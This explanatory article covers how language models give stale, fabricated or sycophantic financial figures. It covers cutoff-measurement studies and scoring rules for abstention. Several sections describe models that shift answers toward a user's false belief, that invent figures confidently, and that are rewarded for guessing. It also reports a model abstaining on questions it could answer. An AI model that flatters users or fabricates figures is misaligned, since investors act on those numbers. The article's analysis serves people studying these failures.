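# Reliability of language models in financial analysis: outdated data, fabrication and sycophancy

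## Where a model's financial figures come from and how they go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them financial questions such as what a company earned last year, whether its shares are expensive, or when to start drawing a pension.

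Language models answer many financial questions correctly. The wrong answers often give an outdated figure, give a figure that no source contains, or shift toward what the user already believes or wants. ESMA (2025), the European Union's securities regulator, warned investors that advice from AI tools can rest on "outdated, incorrect or incomplete information".

### Three places a figure can come from

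When someone asks a model what a company earned last year, the number it gives may come from its training. In that case, the model produces the number because the text it trained on made that number a likely continuation of the sentence; the model contains no table of company profits. To test this kind of knowledge alone, researchers run the model closed-book, with no documents, search or tools. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives the model only a question, four possible answers and instructions for replying.

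A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little or no knowledge from its training text. This date is only approximate. Li and colleagues point out that the cutoff dates AI companies publish differ in scope and definition, and that a model's coverage of company finances varies with the year, the company and how much market attention it gets.

The number may instead come from a document that the user or an application gives the model. For a company listed in the United States, this is typically a 10-K, the annual report that most such companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or a 10-Q, the shorter report due after each of the first three quarters of the financial year. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that the 10-K contains audited financial statements and that the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. The SEC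 does not vouch for its accuracy. Anyone can read the filings for free on the SEC's EDGAR website, so they are a convenient source for test designers who need reference answers, the answers a test treats as correct.

A model can also fetch a figure with a tool, such as a web search or a query to a store of filings. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can call tools as it does so. A typical agent task in finance is to find the right 10-K, take two figures from it and use them in a calculation.

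A filing or web page usually carries a date that a reader can check, but a figure from the model's parameters has none, as Li and colleagues note. The wording of an answer may not show which kind of source its numbers came from. An answer can also combine the two, as when a model with a search tool looks up this morning's share price and divides it by an earnings figure from its training.

### One company, three wrong answers

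The price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) is a good example for showing these failures because it needs only two numbers, the share price and earnings per share (EPS). EPS is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. P/E is the share price divided by EPS, or the number of years of current profit that would equal the price. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) gives the example of a share that sells at $20 while the company earns $2 per share, which makes the P/E 10.

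Now take an invented company, Example Co. Its share price is 60. Its latest 10-K gives EPS of 3.00, and the 10-K of the year before gave 4.00. The correct P/E is therefore 60 divided by 3.00, or 20. A user asks a model for the P/E, and the answer can go wrong like this:

| Answer | EPS behind it | P/E | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.00 | 20 | None: the EPS is in the latest 10-K |
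| Stale | 4.00 | 15 | The EPS is in the previous year's 10-K |
| Fabricated | 3.60 | 16.7 | The EPS is in no filing |
| Sycophantic | None needed (12 would imply 5.00) | 12 | The user remarked that the share "trades at about 12 times earnings" |

A stale answer presents a figure that used to be right as though it were current. Example Co. did earn 4.00 per share in the previous year, so an answer that gave the ratio as 15 "on the previous year's earnings" would be old but accurate. Without that label, the ratio makes the share look cheaper than it is and hides the recent fall of a quarter in profit per share, which is probably the most important fact about the company.

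Fabrication means stating a specific figure or fact that no source supports. The 3.60 is fabricated even though it happens to lie between the two real figures and gives a more accurate ratio than the stale figure does. On the page, it looks the same as a number from a filing.

Many papers use the word hallucination, often for more than made-up figures. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, applies it to output that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information", according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary of FINRA's guidance. By that definition, the stale 15 is also a hallucination. The definition may be precise enough for a compliance department, but it is too broad for someone trying to find out why an answer is wrong. A newer document would correct the 15 but might not stop a model from making numbers up.

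Sycophancy is a change in an answer toward what the user believes or wants that makes the answer less accurate or objective. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested agents on financial questions, defines it as a willingness to make mistakes that the system would not have made without knowledge about the user. Under this definition, an error the model would have made anyway is not sycophancy.

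Agreement is not a fault in itself. If the user had said that the share trades at about 20 times earnings, the model would have been right to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this principle, counting agreement as a failure only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. A test that counts all agreement as failure will penalise a model for agreeing with people who are right.

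### Why each failure needs its own test

A checker who looks for 4.00 in Example Co.'s filings will find it in an audited statement certified by two executives, but for the wrong year. Detecting outdated knowledge therefore requires dated questions about facts that became public in a known month and that nobody could easily have predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of the interest rate a central bank announces at a particular meeting. Asking such questions about successive months shows where a model's knowledge ends.

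Dates are little help in checking the 3.60 figure, because it was never true in any year. The checker has to compare it with a source complete enough that a number's absence is evidence against the figure. A single 10-K is enough to check one company's annual EPS, but not a claim about what analysts expect.

Checking the 12 against a source can show that it is wrong, but not that the user's remark caused the error. To establish that, the tester must ask the same question twice, once with the remark and once without. If the model answers 20 without the remark and 12 with it, the remark caused the error. If it answers 12 both times, the error has another cause, and advising users to keep their opinions to themselves wouldn't help.

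### Why training produces fabrication

A model's financial figures become outdated because its training text ends while companies and markets keep changing. Models also fabricate figures. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even a model trained only on true statements would produce some false ones.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that writes text implicitly sorts possible sentences into valid and invalid, since it gives some a high probability and others a low one. If it cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one of the same form, it will sometimes write the false one. They show that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify sentences as valid or invalid, less some correction terms that are small for the kinds of fact at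 issue. Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because these follow patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the model's error rate on such facts after its first stage of training should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, at least about a fifth of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong.

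The paper does not discuss company earnings, but they closely resemble birthdays. A model can easily learn the form of the sentence (earnings per share were so many dollars and so many cents), but it cannot work out the digits from that form. Hundreds of articles repeat a famous company's earnings per share, while a small company's may appear in its own filing and hardly anywhere else, so models probably invent figures for small companies more often.

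A model could avoid these errors by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". The later stages of training encourage this to some extent, but developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests, and most of those tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten prominent tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of this argument, and found that nine grade this way. Such grading affects how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters of it wrong, but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which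 abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Training on human preferences also pushes models toward confident answers. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training steers the first model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* gives the hypothetical example of a recently retired woman of 63. A chatbot calmly tells her to claim her state pension now and explains its reasoning, and she never calls a financial planner. The answer may have ignored the fact that her spouse is younger and in poor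 health, which can reverse the calculation, and she could not have detected the omission from the chatbot's tone.

### Why training produces agreement

The same feedback can teach a model to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Take a question in which the user has let slip a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before this stage of training. In their idealised model, training changes that share by

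*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are averages of a quantity that grows steeply with the reward, taken over the agreeing and the correcting answers respectively, and *Z* is a positive scaling factor. If agreeing answers do better on this measure, agreement goes up. If correcting answers do better, it goes down. Training of this kind makes no bias of its own; it pushes on whatever tilt the reward model has picked up from its raters.

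Human preference data favours agreeable answers less than is usually suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three large collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, where agreement is appropriate. Still, even a small preference is enough for the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe. In their experiments, gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

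Raters may not be the only source of inappropriate agreement. Developers also use language models as automatic judges during training, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that instructing such a judge to value qualities like supportiveness or empathy raised inappropriate agreement in one small model by about 3 points, compared with instructing it to play those qualities down. The researchers chose qualities that seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows that a judge's instructions can increase inappropriate agreement but gives little evidence of how much they do so in practice.

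### How the failures combine

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula is largest, at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to agree with the false belief or correct it. When the model endorses the false belief only one time in a hundred, the factor is about 0.01, and training has almost no agreement to amplify. It is therefore hard to train a model to abandon a correct figure it knows well, but easy when its knowledge is weak, and that knowledge is weakest for recent company results.

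Suppose a user asks a model about Example Co. and mentions a price of 60 and a multiple of about 12. The model's knowledge cutoff falls before the latest 10-K and it has no search tool, so it has no current EPS to check the remark against. It may divide 60 by 12, report the result of 5.00 as the latest EPS, show the division, and confirm that the user is right. The arithmetic is correct, but the EPS appears in no filing, and the model has worked it out backwards from the user's opinion. Anyone who opens the 10-K will see that the figure is false, though only a second run without the remark would show where it came from.

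Errors are harder to catch when the user and the model rely on the same outdated figure. Suppose the user remembers last year's earnings and remarks that the share trades at about 15 times earnings. The model's knowledge stops at the same year, so it agrees. It still answers 15 when asked again without the remark, and the earnings figure of 4.00 appears in a genuine 10-K. The answer therefore passes the checks for sycophancy and fabrication, and only the filing's date shows that it is outdated.

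## Finding out how recent a model's own financial knowledge is

Anyone who wants to use a figure from a model's memory first needs to know roughly when the model's knowledge ends. Developers publish a cutoff date for many of their models. This date is worth looking up, but it is not enough to establish whether the model's knowledge includes a company's latest results.

### What developers publish

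Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025. Its reference page for developers, *Claude Haiku 4.5*, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025, but its public help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives only the July date. Someone who read only the help page would expect the model to know the results that companies published in April and May 2025. When Li and colleagues tested the model on financial facts from those months, it did little better than guessing.

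OpenAI also gives different dates in different documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's crawler gathered web pages until about May 2026 and that some data was collected as late as 6 August. Many models have no such summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of them, which leaves only the cutoff of 16 February 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

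Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff but warns that in some domains, which it does not name, the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. If company accounts are among those domains, the model may lack more than a year of results that a user would expect it to know from the stated cutoff. Li and colleagues could find no cutoff date for the four Qwen models they tested.

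Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is less reliable than using the date its developer gives. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated cutoffs with the developers' dates and with its own measurements. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, while OpenAI gives July 2024 and the measured date was September 2023.

### Why knowledge fades instead of stopping

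Part of the trouble is that recent training text contains a great deal of old writing. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this with Wikipedia in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them, which is low when the model predicts a text well. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff. Models trained on a collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019.

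Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to the training data. A web crawl made in 2023 includes many pages from earlier years, and the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies, so old versions can outnumber new ones. They give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code is strongest for 2022. The same problem probably affects company results, since websites have had longer to repeat last year's earnings than this year's.

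Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide, so Pęzik and colleagues instead asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score shifted. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's cutoff date for the model, January 2025, matches the second drop but gives no indication of the first.

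In at least eleven models from nine companies, the algorithm used by Pęzik and colleagues placed a drop in scores between 19 and 26 February 2023. They suggest that such drops reflect different stages of training, but nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same week. Perhaps the questions became harder around then. A falling score is evidence of fading knowledge only if the tester can rule out harder questions.

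### How FinCutBench finds the month

FinCutBench, the test by Li and colleagues, applies dated questions to finance and includes a check on difficulty. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in English about US markets and half in Chinese about Chinese markets. They cover four topics equally: the economy and policy, industries, overall market movements, and the price moves of individual assets. One question is how much US consumer prices rose in the year to July 2024 (2.9%), and another is which of four days in August 2024 had the lowest close for the S&P 500 share index (the 5th).

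Each question belongs to the month in which its answer became public. The July inflation figure comes out in August, so a question about it belongs to August. Li and colleagues concede that some facts may have reached professionals before the assigned month.

The model answers each question three times, closed-book, and must choose one of four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. In a separate trial that allowed "I don't know", the models chose it for most questions. Averaging the answers for each month produces a curve of accuracy over time.

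Li and colleagues then test whether the curve falls at all. They take the 13 months up to the model's release and split them in every possible way into an earlier and a later period of at least two months each. They count a decline if, in any split, accuracy in the earlier period is convincingly above both 25% and accuracy in the later period. Because testing many splits makes a false alarm more likely, they tighten the threshold to keep that risk at 5% or less for each model. If they find no decline, they add six earlier months and try again. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, showed no decline over 39 months, most likely because it knew too little about any of them.

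Where there is a decline, they fit a line with three parts: a high plateau, a straight slope and a low plateau. If *S* is the last month of the high plateau and *B* the first month of the low one, the fitted accuracy in a month *t* on the slope is

*low* + (*high* − *low*) × (*B* − *t*) / (*B* − *S*)

The computer tries every permitted pair of months, *S* and *B*, and keeps the pair that fits best, with *B* as the boundary. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the line falls from October 2025 (*S*) to June 2026 (*B*) and is halfway down by February 2026. For Haiku 4.5 the two months are adjacent, and accuracy fell from 37.0% on the January 2025 questions to 27.2% on the February ones. Li and colleagues accept a boundary only if it moves by no more than a month when they require the low plateau to last three months instead of two.

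To see how much the date depends on the particular questions, they repeat the procedure 1,000 times, each time drawing a new set at random from the original questions, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. GPT-6 Astra's boundary was June 2026 in 97.4% of the reruns. For Haiku 4.5, only 45.7% gave February 2025 and about a tenth gave no date, so its boundary's match to the month with Anthropic's date is partly luck.

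The check on whether later questions were harder uses four older Qwen2.5 models, all released before the months in question. They scored close to 25% on average, and their accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points between the first four and last four months of each window. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 points and Astra's by 50.2, which is too much for harder questions to explain. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the older models. That difference is real but small, because Gemini had comparatively little knowledge of these facts to begin with.

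### How old the knowledge was at release

The table below gives the measured boundaries for five commercial models. The last column is the number of reports that a US company with a December year-end would typically have filed between the boundary month and the model's release. This assumes a 10-K in February and 10-Qs around the start of May, August and November.

| Model | Released | Developer's knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary (middle 90% of reruns) | Months from boundary to release | Reports missed at release |
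|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 (Jun 2026) | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 16 Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 (Mar–Jun 2026) | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | Mar 2026; Jan 2025 in some domains | Mar 2026 (Mar–Jun 2026) | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 Oct 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 (Mar–Jul 2026) | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 Oct 2025 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 (Jul 2024–Apr 2025) | 8 | 3 |

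Haiku 4.5's knowledge was eight months out of date when the model was released. It was missing companies' 10-Ks for 2024 and their 10-Qs for the first two quarters of 2025, so a user who asked that day for a company's latest annual earnings could easily have received the 2023 figure. The gap grows because people keep using a model long after its release. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 almost a year later, anyone still using Haiku 4.5 without search would have been missing seven reports.

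The count for GPT-5.6 Sol is less reassuring than it looks, because the boundary is the month in which accuracy stops falling. Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025, seven months earlier. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's dates as conservative because the measured boundaries come later, which is right for the end of the decline. But the beginning matters more to someone who needs a dependable figure, and OpenAI's date of February 2026 is about three months too late for that purpose. A 10-K filed in February 2026 and a 10-Q filed in May both fall within the decline, when the model knows only some of the facts.

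June 2026 was also the latest boundary the procedure could have returned for Sol, because Sol's data ended in July and the low plateau has to last at least two months. Sol's accuracy may still have been falling when the data ended.

### Different dates for different facts

A single boundary date for each model also averages over differences between subjects. Haiku 5.5's knowledge of whole-market price paths ended in March 2026, its knowledge of industries in June, and its knowledge of the economy and policy in August. The August date is later than the training cutoff Anthropic gives and is the latest the procedure allowed, so it may partly reflect good guesses. Li and colleagues found no decline in the model's knowledge of individual assets' price moves, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge was current, since the model may never have had much of it.

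Gemini's March 2026 boundary is based on economic and policy facts, the only one of the four categories in which its accuracy measurably fell. The boundary isn't evidence that Gemini can accurately report how a particular share performed in February 2026. For Haiku 4.5, no single category produced a usable date.

Some models also answer questions about US markets more accurately than questions about Chinese markets. Astra answered 67.1% of the US questions correctly and 57.4% of the Chinese ones. The gap was 10.0 percentage points for Sol and 7.1 for Haiku 5.5, while the other six models in the comparison showed no significant difference. Because all the US questions are in English and all the questions about China are in Chinese, the test cannot separate the effect of language from that of market. Higher accuracy on a market also does not necessarily mean more recent knowledge of it. Sol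 was more accurate on the US questions, but its boundary for the US was March 2026, three months before its boundary for China.

### Earnings from memory

Li and colleagues tested directly whether models know what a company earned, using 50 large US companies. They gave each model a company's name, its ticker and a quarter, and required a number for diluted EPS, which also counts shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. They then compared the answers for quarters reported before the model's decline began with those for quarters reported after its boundary.

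GPT-5.6 Sol answered 87.33% of questions correctly for results published between May and October 2025, and 31.33% for those published between July and October 2026. Some of that fall could reflect later quarters being harder to guess, so an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, served as the control. It fell from 13.33% to 4.00% on the same questions. Subtracting the control's fall leaves a drop of 46.67 percentage points for Sol and 16.33 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model. Haiku 5.5 fell from 40.33% to 29.67% and Qwen3.8-27B from 20.67% to 13.67%, but neither fell significantly more than the control.

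The scoring rule helps explain why Sol was still right nearly a third of the time about results it should hardly have known. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. If a company earned $2.00 per share in the quarter, any answer from $1.80 to $2.20 was correct. Large companies' earnings often change little from one year to the next, so a model that remembers older quarters can land in that range without knowing the result.

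Another part of the experiment suggests that this is what happened. Li and colleagues asked the models to forecast the same quarters as of a date before each began, using the company's four most recent sets of quarterly figures and its management's guidance. In the later period, after the boundary, Sol's answers from memory were about as accurate as its forecasts, with 31.33% and 32.33% within the tolerance. In the earlier period, its answers from memory were far more accurate, at 87.33% against 60.22% for its forecasts.

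An answer that counts as a hit can also be too imprecise for the purpose. With the same 10% tolerance, any figure from 2.70 to 3.30 would count as a hit for Example Co.'s annual EPS of 3.00. At a share price of 60, those figures give P/E ratios from 22.2 down to 18.2.

### Ranking shares and funds

Li and colleagues also looked for the boundary in a task closer to investing. Each month, four models sorted 30 shares and funds into expected best, middling and worst performers, using price data from before that month. The forecasts were scored by their rank correlation with actual performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the US market, the models' average score relative to the control fell by 0.331 between the months before the decline and the months after the boundary, a fall that chance would produce about once in 200 tries. In China it fell by 0.051, which chance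 could easily have produced.

Look-ahead bias, meaning that the models had ranked US assets well because they remembered how the prices moved, doesn't fit these results. Before the decline, the four models beat the control by only 0.047 on average, and after the boundary they were 0.284 below it. A model that loses its memory of past outcomes should fall to the level of one that never had it, not far below. Three of the four models also had only three months of data after the boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that market conditions and task difficulty affect these comparisons, and here these factors may account for most of the fall. The earnings test is much better evidence that the boundary matters.

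### A small version to run yourself

The individual US shares in FinCutBench are those of well-known companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and the earnings test covers only large US companies. Someone who follows smaller companies has to test a model's knowledge of them separately, which can be done in an afternoon.

To test how recent a model's financial knowledge is, a user can list the diluted EPS that five companies reported for each of the last twelve quarters, along with the month each company published the result. The earnings releases and filings have both. The figures should be as first reported, because a later share split changes them. The user then turns off web search, file access and any memory of past chats, and asks for one figure at a time, each in a new conversation: "What diluted EPS did Example Co. report for the quarter ended 30 June 2025? Give one number." Li and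 colleagues also told the models that no tools or internet search were available. That statement is worth adding to the prompt, but the tools still need to be switched off.

A tester can ask each question three times and sort the results by month of publication. Counting only answers within a cent or two as correct is best, since the 10% tolerance lets in too many guesses. The tester can also work out how often the figure from the same quarter a year earlier would have counted as correct. If the model does no better than that, it is probably extrapolating.

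Testing five companies is enough to detect a drop like Sol's. A model with an 87% chance of being right on each company will get two or fewer of the five right only about 2% of the time, and one with a 31% chance will get four or five right about 4% of the time. Five companies are too few to detect a fall from 40% to 30%, like that of Haiku 5.5, but this matters little because a model that is wrong about most companies even in its best months is too unreliable to be a source for earnings figures.

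If the model gets a company wrong in every quarter, including those of two or three years ago, its knowledge of that company was never good, and a later cutoff would not help. For other companies, an analyst can find the last publication month for which the answers were still reliable and give the model the filing for anything newer. Companies report earnings in bunches, so the test shows the quarter in which the model's knowledge fades but not the month. Adding a few monthly facts, such as inflation figures or central bank decisions, narrows down the date for economic knowledge, though knowledge of company results may have faded earlier. The test is worth repeating from time to time even if the model's name stays the same, since developers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

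## Measuring invented figures when the model answers from memory

The do-it-yourself test above counts only correct answers, so "I don't know" and an invented number get the same mark. A test for fabrication has to count them separately, because a user may put an invented figure such as 3.60 straight into a spreadsheet but opens the 10-K after reading "I don't know".

### Right, wrong or no number

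In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for a named company's revenue in a given financial year, then used a program to look for a number in each reply. They counted a number as correct if it was less than 10% away from the true revenue, and as a hallucination if it was further off. They counted replies without a number separately.

The true figures came from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They cover 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022, for a total of 197,011 questions. In February 2025, Shah and colleagues put all of the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. These models are now several generations old, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of current models. The study is still useful for its method and for its evidence on which companies and years the models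 get wrong.

Llama-3-70B gave the correct revenue for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but 6.32% in 1995. US companies' filings have been online since about 1995, so the older figures were public, but probably far less text repeats them. Changes in the list of companies don't explain the trend, since it also appeared among 430 companies with accounts for all 43 years. All four models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. Shah and colleagues don't explain this dip, but it looks like the decline in recent knowledge that Li and colleagues later measured month by month.

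The 10% line is a crude way to identify fabrication because it would count both the stale 4.00 and the fabricated 3.60 for Example Co.'s EPS as hallucinations. Comparing each wrong answer with the company's figures for neighbouring years would separate many of the stale answers from the fabricated ones. Shah and colleagues found that moving the line to 5% or 20% barely changed the link between a company's size and GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly.

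### Why larger companies drew more correct and more wrong answers

Shah and colleagues measured size by market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. The table below shows their results converted into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each number is the factor by which the odds rise when a company is ten times larger, with the year held constant.

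| Model | Odds of a correct figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

Correct and wrong figures can both become more common because replies without a number become rarer. Here is an invented example, with 100 questions about small companies and 100 about large ones:

| Reply | Small companies | Large companies |
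|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong figure | 30 | 35 |
| No number | 60 | 15 |

The model gives five more wrong figures for the large companies than for the small ones, but a smaller share of its figures for the large companies are wrong (41%, compared with 75% for the small ones).

Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts suggests that models invent figures more often for small companies. This is probably still true as a share of the figures a model gives. But it was not true as a share of all the questions Shah and colleagues asked, because the models more often gave no number for obscure companies. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more confident about large companies. A familiar name may prompt a model to give a number even when it has no reliable memory of that year. If so, users get less warning of invented figures for well-known companies, because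 the models seldom declined to answer questions about them.

Shah and colleagues also report that wrong figures were more common in the years for which the models gave more correct ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because their yearly rate divides the wrong figures by only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. In the invented example, that rate would be 33% for small companies (30 out of 90) and 70% for large ones (35 out of 50), although the number of wrong figures hardly changes. The comparison by company size avoids this problem because it divides by all the questions.

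In a smaller experiment, Shah and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the past revenue of 2,751 companies, forecast the next year's, and then either recommend buying or selling the shares or answer that it lacked enough information. For a company ten times larger, the odds of a "buy" were about 8% higher and the odds of answering that it lacked information were about 6% lower. These differences are small, and a company's size could affect the recommendation through something other than the model's recall of its revenue.

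### Wrong memories and worse forecasts

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, examined more directly whether a wrong memory does more damage than a missing one. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on yes-or-no events and prices serve as probability estimates. The questions cover nine subjects, including companies, economics and financial markets, but also elections, entertainment and climate.

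The researchers asked each model for the outcomes of 1,300 events that ended between January 2023 and January 2025, with instructions to answer if it remembered and not to make anything up if it didn't. They sorted the replies into wrong outcomes, right outcomes with errors in the supporting details, fully correct memories, and no memory. Then, for each forecast, they found the ten past events with the most similar wording and calculated the share in each group.

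Each forecast was scored by its squared error. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the error is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. If a model remembered the wrong outcome for three of the ten similar events, its expected error was about 0.06 higher than if it had remembered the right outcomes with some wrong details (a coefficient of 0.20). If it had no memory of those three, its expected error was about 0.02 higher (a coefficient of 0.07). Forecasts were no better when memories were fully correct than when they had the right outcome but some wrong details.

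The estimates are imprecise. The 95% range is about 0.09 to 0.31 for wrong memories and just above zero to 0.13 for missing ones, so the two overlap. The study is also observational, as Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge. If the training text covers a subject badly, the model may both misremember it and forecast it badly, without one causing the other. For events that had not yet happened, the study measured how far the model's forecast was from the market price, but a model that disagrees with the market may turn out to be right. The study is therefore modest evidence that confident errors are worse than gaps, and little evidence about company accounts in particular.

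### Letting the model abstain

If a wrong memory is worse than none, a model should abstain when its knowledge is weak. Li and colleagues tested this with FinCutBench, their set of dated multiple-choice questions on finance. They asked each of the 1,800 questions for January to September 2026 three times in two formats, one that required the model to choose one of four options and one that also let it reply "IDK" (I don't know). The table shows the results for five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, which belongs to the same model family as Sol and Luna. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures.

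| Model | Correct when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Correct when allowed to abstain | Wrong when allowed to abstain | Correct among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 18.9% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 57.0% |
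| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 69.9% |

The extra option removed most of the wrong answers, but also most of the correct ones. Luna's wrong answers fell from 64.4% of questions to 7.3%, and its correct answers fell from 35.6% to 9.8%.

Astra declined to answer most often. It answered only about 194 times out of 5,400 and was wrong about three times. Much of this caution was justified, because many questions concern events after the model's knowledge ends. Four of the trial's nine months fall in or after June 2026, the model's measured cutoff.

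Yet Astra also abstained on many questions that it could have answered. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either recalls the answer or picks one of the four options at random. To get 53.8% right, Astra would have to recall about 38% of the answers and get a quarter of the rest right by chance. When it could abstain, it answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly. The 38% is a rough estimate, because a model may have enough information to rule out two options but not to choose between the other two. But the gap between 38% and 3.5% is too large for such partial information to explain all of it.

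### What a wrong answer should cost

Whether Astra was too cautious depends on how bad a wrong answer is. A scoring rule can make this explicit by taking off a penalty, *k*, for each wrong answer:

score = correct answers − *k* × wrong answers

An abstention scores zero. The table applies this rule to Astra and Luna, per 100 questions.

| Model and instruction | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
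| Astra, must answer | 53.8 | 7.6 | −38.6 |
| Astra, may abstain | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Luna, must answer | 35.6 | −28.8 | −93.2 |
| Luna, may abstain | 9.8 | 2.5 | −4.8 |

With no penalty, both models score best when they must answer, and when both may abstain, Luna outscores the more cautious Astra because it answers more often. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading for rewarding guesses. At a penalty of 1, Luna does better when it may abstain, and Astra outscores Luna when both have that option. Astra still scores slightly higher when forced to answer, but this reverses at a penalty of about 1.1. At a penalty of 2, both models do better with the option to abstain, but Luna still scores below zero, so a user would be better off with a model that never answered.

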